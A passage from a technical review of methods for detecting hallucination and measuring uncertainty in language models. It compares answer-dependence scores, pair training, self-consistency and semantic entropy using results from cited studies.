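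The share of correct answers to a question was usually close to 1 with accurate passages and close to 0 with misleading ones. The most informative questions were those that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time on its own, but less than 40% of the time with the misleading passage. On these questions, the model had the knowledge but followed the passage. This conflict should have raised its measured uncertainty, which instead stayed low or fell.

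The uncertainty result is weaker evidence than the change in answers. Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Their measure falls as the top logits rise, so adding the same amount to every logit would lower the measured uncertainty without changing any probability.

This reliance also inflates apparent ignorance, but it distorts $C$ less than copying does. Suppose a model gives London a 98% probability of being the capital and Paris 2%, but would answer Paris 90% of the time if the prompt named it. Then $C$ is about 0.02 for Paris and nearly 1 for London. Both scores are sensible, even though the prompt easily sways the model. $C$ is less reliable when a question has several valid answers. If a model correctly gives one of them a 50% probability, and 95% once the prompt states it, $C$ falls to 0.53 even though the answer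 is valid.

Pair training should correct this for answers the source gives, since the pairs show how strongly one such answer predicts another. But if the source is truthful, no training pair contains a misleading passage, so pair training doesn't teach the model how to respond to one.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city and recorded the models' confidence. A follow-up prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also either gave advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, or left the advice blank. Gemma 3 12B, their main model, answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 variations.

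Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When given no advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, even though a model's own answer gives it no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers.

Three further experiments tested possible explanations:

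- To check for copying, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong one as the model's earlier answer. Gemma switched 74.5% of the time, against 8.8% when the display showed its real answer. Mere copying can't explain that difference, though keeping a plainly wrong answer a quarter of the time suggests that the display still had some pull.
- To check whether text in the prompt simply outweighs memory, they invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt. The bias was as large as before, with change rates of 17.2% for visible answers and 33.2% for hidden ones.
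- To check whether ownership matters, they told Gemma that the first answer came from another model. The bias vanished, with change rates of 33.2% and 31.3%.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same thing with a different method. They showed six open models each option of a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own answer or as the user's, and asked how likely that option was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16, 18 or 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they asked, when the option was presented as the model's own answer.

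This is close to the opposite of what a test for ignorance needs. Gemma's own answer, which contained no new information, had a large effect on how often Gemma changed its answer, while another model's answer, which may contain new information, had no measurable effect. A prompt that presents the first answer as the model's own will therefore exaggerate the model's ignorance if we interpret dependence on that answer as missing knowledge, and hide it if we interpret persistence as confidence. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the second interpretation when it checks whether a model keeps its answer after a request to think again.

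A model can also become committed to a wrong statement within a single answer. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that a model can't reliably answer in one step, such as whether a number is prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No". ChatGPT was wrong 60% of the time and GPT-4 83%, and they then supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation, but when asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor. When questioned separately about their own false claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The version published in 2024 adds LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%.

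The percentages may somewhat overstate how often models recognise their mistakes. The correct reply to the separate question was "no" in all three sets, so a model that tended to answer "no" would appear to recognise its mistakes. Still, the example shows how a false statement can follow from an earlier one rather than from a gap in knowledge about the statement itself. GPT-4 did lack a way to test for primes in one step, but its false claim about 13 wrongly suggested a different gap.

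Pair training should remove commitment between the two answers, because the person who writes the second has never seen the first and has no reason to defend it. Commitment within an answer would remain, because an expert who starts with a mistake may also defend it, and the model would learn to imitate that.

### Moving away from a correct answer

A prompt that asks for "another answer" can instead make the second answer differ from the first, since people who ask for another answer often want a different one. Even a request to check can make a model back away from its answer. In *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* (2024), researchers repeatedly asked a model "Are you sure?", and it often began its next reply by apologising for an error. Its accuracy stayed around 45%, and the model became more overconfident with each round.

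A high correction rate can be misleading when a question has only two possible answers. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 98% of its wrong verdicts on whether an argument was valid when prompted to reconsider. A model that always changed its verdict would correct every error, but it would also replace every correct verdict with a wrong one.

The effect on a score depends on the formula. Take a question with two equally common valid answers, A and B, for which the model's first prediction is exactly right:

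| What the model does after seeing A | Probability of A | $C$ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts as before | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Usually repeats A | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Usually avoids A | 0.05 | 10 | 0.49 |

The model treats B the same way. Mutual information can't distinguish repetition from avoidance, so both look like ignorance. $C$ separates them because avoidance pushes it above 1.

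The error is more dangerous when the model doesn't know the fact. Seeing A might raise A's probability from 0.5 to 0.95, while the request for another answer lowers it back to 0.5. $C$ would then be 1 and the mutual information zero, as if the model knew the answer. Pair training removes this error if the two people answer the same question separately.

### How far models depart from Bayes' rule

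If these biases were small or constant, one could correct for them. Kumaran and colleagues could check this, because an adviser's stated accuracy determines how much a model should change its confidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of A, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A should fall to

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

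When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice on average 2.58 times as strongly as it should have. In the example, that would lower the probability to about 0.37. Its reaction to supporting advice was close to correct, at 1.10 times the right strength, so no single correction factor would fix both. Showing Gemma its first answer adds a further increase in confidence.

Falck and colleagues got mixed results from their drift tests. They showed models 50 zeros and ones from a source with a fixed chance of a one, had the models continue the sequence, and checked whether the predicted average stayed constant. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over 25 further values, with GPT-4 as the main exception. More of them drifted over 100 values. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed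 on short descriptions of patients.

The short runs are mildly encouraging for methods that generate only one further answer. But the models were given 50 observations, whereas a factual question usually comes with none. The older GPT-3 also did better on the zeros and ones than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, possibly because the newer two were instruction-tuned.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

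Instruction tuning is part of post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured its effect on calibration with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They compared each base model with its post-trained version, both with and without the special format that marks the turns of a conversation. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

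| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate but less well calibrated. Most of the loss of calibration came from the change in weights, and the chat format added a little.

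In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at free-form answers to 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the model gave the answer's tokens an average probability of at least 0.95. Across five pairs of models, the base versions made 38 to 104 such errors each and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that most of the increase in confident errors comes from the weights. For Llama 3 8B, confident errors rose from 18 to 637 with the chat format but only to 108 without it. About half of the increase remained without the chat format for Mistral 7B, and about a third for Qwen3 8B. The format may matter more for extreme errors than for average calibration.

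Self-cheating is especially bad at detecting confident errors, because they show no sign that the model doesn't know the answer. The probability after a copy can't exceed 1, so $C$ can't be lower than the first probability. If a model gives the tokens of a false four-token answer an average probability of 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.81, and $C$ is at least 0.81 no matter how the model reacts to the copy.

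Some of the calibration lost in post-training can be recovered. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended a model's weights from before and after post-training. Some blends were more accurate than either original model and regained much of the lost calibration. Huang's group instead changed the training objective and cut Mistral's confident errors by up to 35% compared with the standard objective, which is modest relative to a fourteenfold increase.

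*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) is more directly relevant to pairs. Reinforcement learning had made Qwen3 models overconfident, so the researchers fine-tuned them with an ordinary prediction loss. For the open-ended tasks, they used correct answers that the models had generated themselves. The average calibration error was 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a version that received more reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on pairs uses the same kind of loss, so it might recalibrate the first prediction while teaching the model to make the second. There is no known test of pair training on a large language model, and the largest transformer that Johnson and colleagues used had 85 million parameters.

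### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes the probability of the answer much harder to compute. If $r$ stands for a possible chain of reasoning, the probability of answer $y$ is a sum over all of them:

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \sum_r \hat p(r \mid x)\,\hat p(y \mid r, x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, and a single chain is a poor substitute. Suppose half of a model's chains conclude that an event happened in 1912 and half conclude 1913, and after either chain the model gives the chosen year a probability of 0.99. Scoring the answer after one chain would then show near certainty, although the model is evenly split between the two years. Self-cheating would also miss the split, because the chain already names the year and a copy of the answer would add no information.

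Sampling many chains and averaging gives an estimate of the sum. With 100 chains, an estimate of 50% is typically off by five percentage points. $C$ needs two such estimates, one with the copy in the prompt and one without, so its typical error would be about 14% if both were near 50%. An answer that only one chain in 1,000 supports would usually not appear in the sample.

This requires access to the reasoning and to the token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has both. Users of a commercial model depend on what its provider returns, which can differ between models from the same company. For example, Kumaran and colleagues could analyse the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o but not that of its reasoning model o1-preview, because o1-preview's logits were inaccessible. Log-probabilities for newly generated text wouldn't be enough, since self-cheating has to score text the user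 supplies.

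## Agreement between independent answers compared with dependence on a first answer

A common way to check what a model knows is to ask it the same question ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. People usually take agreement among the ten answers as a sign of knowledge. With self-cheating, the model sees its first answer before giving the second, so agreement can be a sign of ignorance instead. For example, the π model's second answer about digit 2506 matched the first because the model had no better information about the digit.

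The cheat-corrected variance $V$ contains both kinds of agreement. With $p_1(y)$ for the probability of an answer at first and $p_2(y)$ for its probability after a copy of itself, adding up $V$ over all possible answers gives

$$\sum_y V(y) = \sum_y p_1(y)\,p_2(y) \;-\; \sum_y p_1(y)^2$$

The first sum on the right is the chance that a second answer matches the first when the model has seen the first. The second sum is the chance that two answers match when the model gives them separately. If a model can't tell whether a coin has a 90% or 10% chance of heads, these chances are 82% and 50%, and the difference of 0.32 is the $V$ of heads plus the $V$ of tails. Comparing separate answers measures only the second chance, which would also be 50% for a fair coin.

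### Self-consistency and semantic entropy

Self-consistency is the simplest measure of agreement between separate answers:

1. Sample several answers to the question, with any reasoning the model writes before them.
2. Discard the reasoning and keep the final answers.
3. Return the most frequent answer, and use its share of the samples as the confidence.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared self-consistency with two signals that take less computation, the average token probability and the confidence the model states in words. On school maths problems, self-consistency gave a correct answer from Llama 3 8B a higher score than a wrong one 89% of the time, against 69% for token probability and 64% for stated confidence. On factual questions, the figures were 75%, 52% and 61%.

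Counting works well for numbers and multiple-choice options, but free-form answers rarely match word for word. Semantic entropy, which researchers at the University of Oxford developed, therefore groups answers by meaning:

1. Sample several answers.
2. Use a language model to check whether each answer implies the other, in both directions, and group those that do. "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" would go into one group.
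3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or just count them.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose that ten answers to a question about a date name 1912 six times, 1913 three times and 1915 once. Using counts, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

and the self-consistency score for 1912 is 0.6. If the ten answers all used different words, the entropy without grouping would be $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the same as for ten different years.

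### Four cases

The table shows what the two approaches should ideally report if one ignores differences in wording:

| Case | Entropy of separate answers | Verdict from agreement | $C$ | Verdict from dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model knows | 0 | Trust | 1 | Trust |
| An unknown fact with ten equally likely candidates | 2.30 | Distrust | 0.1 | Distrust |
| A question with ten equally common valid answers | 2.30 | Distrust, wrongly | 1 | Trust |
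| A falsehood the model has learned firmly | 0 | Trust, wrongly | 1 | Trust, wrongly |

If the model has learned the fact, every sample contains it, and showing the model an earlier answer has no effect. If it hasn't, its separate answers are spread across the ten candidates. Showing it one of them raises that candidate's probability from 0.1 to 1, so $C$ is 0.1. Both approaches classify both cases correctly.

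The two measures differ on a request such as "Name a prime number below 30", which has ten valid answers. Independent answers scatter as widely as guesses would, so the entropy is again 2.30 and a correct answer looks like a hallucination. But one person's choice of 7 doesn't make the next person more likely to choose 7. A model that has learned this from pairs of answers gives 7 the same probability whether or not it has seen 7 as a first answer, so $C$ is 1.

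Neither approach detects a falsehood that the model has learned firmly. The model repeats it in every sample, so the entropy is zero. Its probability is already close to 1, so showing the model a copy of the answer can hardly raise it further. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the 2024 *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), an account of the work by the research group OATML, notes that people now use "hallucination" for almost every kind of error, although there is no reason to expect a single mechanism behind them all. *Position*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, argues that most uncertainty methods are just clustering algorithms, which measure whether a model's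 answers are consistent with each other but not whether they are correct.

If the source repeats a myth, a $C$ of 1 is correct, because the answer is false but not a statistical hallucination. But if the source gives the true answer and the model has learned a false one, $C$ is misleading. Calibration on pairs limits how often this can happen but doesn't show which answers are affected.

Agreement has an advantage when only some people believe a myth. Suppose half of the people behind the training data give the true answer, the other half the false one, and the model has learned both shares exactly. Its independent answers then split evenly, and the user can tell from the entropy of 0.69 that something is in dispute. $C$ is 1 for both answers, because the disagreement is part of the source and the model has nothing left to learn about it. The supposed false alarm would be useful to a user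 who wants the truth rather than a good imitation of the source.

### What each approach needs

| | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy | $C$ from a pair-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per question | About 10 | About 10 | 1 |
| Further computation | Almost none | Up to 90 checks of meaning for 10 answers | One pass over two copies of the answer |
| Judge of equivalent meaning | Only for free-form answers | Yes | No |
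| Paired training data | No | No | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | No | Optional | Yes, for text the user supplies |

Johnson and colleagues write that most methods based on several samples compare many answers when the model is in use, whereas theirs needs two answers per question only during training. Pair training therefore adds computation once, in advance, while sampling adds it for every question. Iterative prompting needs both the samples and about a hundred conditional probabilities. In a University of Oxford article, Yarin Gal, the senior author of the semantic entropy study, said the extra computation was well worth it where reliability matters.

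Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a model's probabilities. If the model answers 1912 with a probability of 60%, the share of 1912 among ten answers is typically off by 15 percentage points. An alternative answer with a probability of 10% is missing from ten samples about 35% of the time. $C$ has no sampling error, but errors in the model's two probabilities can distort it badly.

The judge of equivalent meaning is another source of error. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used two automatic judges to decide whether answers matched the reference answers. One accepted "2001" for "2001 fiscal year" and the other didn't. They put Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AmbigQA as a whole at 53% and 33%. Deciding which samples belong together raises the same difficulty. Johnson's group also note that such comparisons may not suit tasks without well-defined correct answers. (On the π task, where a lookup table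 replaced the judge, ranking replies by $C$ worked as well as clustering them or better.)

Agreement has a practical advantage because it needs only the final answers, so it works with a closed model and a long chain of reasoning. Computing $C$ for a reasoning model would require many sampled chains and access to the model's probabilities.

### Why agreement works on questions with one answer

Tomov and colleagues explain why agreement does so well on standard tests. If a question has only one right answer, the model's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. High entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a high probability, so the error is large. If no answer has more than 50%, for example, the error is at least 0.69.

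Low entropy is less conclusive, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer. But a well-trained model can't make this mistake often. Suppose its average loss is 0.5 and it assigns one answer a probability of at least 95% on half of the questions. When that answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 5%, so the loss is at least 3.0. Such errors can therefore occur on at most a sixth of all questions, or a third of those answered confidently. This also limits how common firmly learned falsehoods can be, but only on questions like those used to measure the loss.

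Both arguments fail when a question has several correct answers, because a perfect model should then have high entropy, and a model with low entropy may have missed most of the correct answers.

To test this, Tomov's group estimated how often each valid answer should occur by counting how often Wikipedia mentions it together with key words from the question, and used a language model to check that the passages stated the fact. This gave them 468 questions based on an existing set called MAQA and 2,553 based on AmbigQA. They measured the model's error as the distance between its answer probabilities and these estimates. The table shows how often each score ranked two questions correctly by the size of that error. The ranges cover base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, and 0.5 is chance:

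| Score | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA version | AmbigQA version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three different models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

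On the questions with the most varied answers, many of the scores did worse than chance. High entropy on these questions was a sign that the model had captured the variety of answers.

The Wikipedia counts are a rough stand-in for a source's answers, though counts from another large collection of text gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that the test is stricter than checking whether answers are true. A model that always names heat as a component of the fire triangle never gives a false answer, but it has a large error by this measure because it never names fuel or oxygen. Near-chance results here therefore don't imply that semantic entropy is equally bad at catching false answers. In the test by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, which did count wrong answers, semantic entropy performed worse on AmbigQA but was still clearly useful.

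The wording of a question also matters. Yang and colleagues (2025), whose questions are the basis for the MAQA version, found that entropy and consistency remained reliable on questions with several answers when they asked models to list all the valid answers at once. A request for all three components of the fire triangle has only one correct list, so most of the variation between answers disappears.

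### Attempts to separate ambiguity from ignorance

Staliūnaitė's group tried to improve the existing scores by estimating how ambiguous each question is. They trained one network to predict ambiguity and used its output to weight two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for the rest. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect ranking of wrong answers and 0 is chance, this raised semantic entropy's result for Qwen3-14B from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA.

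In one example, the question was how many levels the video game Pac-Man has. Both 256, the total, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising, are acceptable answers. An error predictor that used only semantic entropy gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. When the researchers subtracted a penalty based on predicted ambiguity, the figure fell to practically zero.

Recognising ambiguity probably doesn't account for all of this improvement. The network identified ambiguous questions only moderately well, ranking an ambiguous question above an unambiguous one about 73% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on TriviaQA. Yet on TriviaQA, its predictions raised the score from iterative prompting to 0.57, while the reference labels left it at about 0.20. The features used to predict ambiguity included other uncertainty scores and the number of different meanings among the samples,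 so they probably also helped to predict errors directly. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used for the final results, which tends to make results look better.

Nan and colleagues looked for the cause of disagreement in the answers themselves. When they asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers named Arthur Meighen and said he took office in July, while others named Robert Borden and said he served until July. Both answers were correct, and they differed because the question did not specify a month. Seeing this requires reading the full answers rather than just counting the names.

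They therefore gave a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, ten answers to each high-entropy question and asked it to attribute the disagreement to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. As a check, they clarified the questions and measured the entropy again. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, entropy fell by 37% where o1-mini had selected ambiguity and by 24% where it had selected missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 42% and 30%. Entropy fell more for the questions labelled ambiguous, as it should, but the gap is small for a method meant to separate the two causes. The check is also indirect, because a clarified question may contain information that the model lacked. And the method can't diagnose a firmly learned falsehood, since it examines only questions on which the answers disagree.

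### Checking whether an answer is stable

Some newer methods replace the ten samples with a single second answer to a slightly altered prompt. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked each question normally, then again with the answer already begun as "I am not sure but it could be". They tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, on about 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, the second answer was consistent with the first for 88% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. On Natural Questions, the figures were 90% and 43%.

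The detector uses a separate language model to judge whether the two answers contradict each other. On the full sets of 5,949 and 3,610 questions, its best versions ranked answers correctly 75% and 74% of the time, compared with 67% and 64% for semantic entropy. The plain log-probability of the answer reached 74% and 68%, so the detector's advantage on HotpotQA, the larger set, was only one percentage point. The best opening on HotpotQA was "It must be", which expresses certainty, so changing the prompt seems to matter more than expressing doubt.

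Joo's group also compared log-probabilities, but differently from $C$. They divided the length-adjusted probability of the second answer by that of the first, even when the two answers differed. With the doubtful opening, this ratio fell somewhat more for wrong answers than for correct ones. But among answers that stayed the same, it was mostly no better than chance at finding the wrong ones. Between 33% and 48% of wrong answers stayed the same, depending on the opening.

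This method only predicts error. An opening such as "I am not sure" contains no information about the answer, so a change in the second answer can't show what the model learned from it. A model asked for a prime below 30 might answer 7 and then 11, both correct, and the detector would still treat the change as a warning.

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) uses an even simpler test for multiple-choice questions. The program asks each question twice, adding the option "I don't know" the second time, and withholds the answer if the model's choice changes. The experiments covered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks, with 100 questions for each combination. The share of questions with a wrong answer fell from 40% to 20%, but the program also withheld correct answers to about 9% of the questions. The combined share of wrong answers and withheld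 correct answers fell by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 7.7 when the models checked their own answers.

The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B changed a wrong answer to "I don't know" twice and to another option 21 times. The program inserted "I don't know" at a random position, so some of these changes may be due to the order of the options rather than ignorance. The researchers did not compare the method with repeated sampling. The method helped weak models most and didn't help where a model was already about 85% correct, so it may add little for the strongest current models. Each question had only one correct option, so this test too shows only that the method predicts error, and not whether it can tell error from valid variation between answers.

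### Using small models to estimate disagreement

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to measure epistemic uncertainty directly, unlike the two stability tests. The method starts from the idea of an ensemble, a set of plausible versions of a model. If the versions make different predictions, their disagreement reflects ignorance. If they all make the same spread-out prediction, the spread reflects variety. On a yes-or-no question, for example, two versions disagree strongly if one gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the other 10%, but not at all if both give it 50%.

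Running many versions of a large model is expensive, so Park's group trained small models to imitate it. Programs that speed up text generation often already use such draft models to propose tokens, which the large model then checks. The estimate for each token has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(q_k \,\|\, p_T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(q_k \,\|\, \bar q) + D(\bar q \,\|\, p_T)$$

Here $q_k$ is the prediction of draft $k$, $\bar q$ is the average over the $K$ drafts, $p_T$ is the average prediction of the large model's plausible versions, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term on the right measures how much the drafts disagree, and the second measures how far their average is from the large model's. Training the drafts on separate portions of the data keeps them from becoming too similar.

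The researchers tested draft models with 3 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 8B on the maths problems of GSM8K. As a reference, they made three copies of the large model, added random noise to the copies' weights, and measured how much the copies disagreed. Training the drafts reduced the typical error relative to this reference from 0.33 to 0.20 but didn't improve the detection of wrong answers. Trained drafts ranked answers correctly 78.4% of the time, untrained drafts 78.5%, and a more computationally intensive method that repeatedly alters the large model 78.2%. Drafts with 1 billion parameters reached 77.8% with 42% less computation than that method.

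In principle, this method can distinguish a model's ignorance from the variety expected when a question has several right answers, but the experiment did not test that. It used school maths problems, which have one right answer, and its reference was how much altered copies of one model disagreed, not how far the model was from the truth. If all the copies make the same mistake, drafts that imitate them well will agree on it too. Tomov and colleagues' results add to this doubt, since disagreement among three separately developed models did no better than chance on the MAQA version. They cite pair training as a more promising direction because it makes uncertainty part of what the model learns, but they did not test it on their questions.
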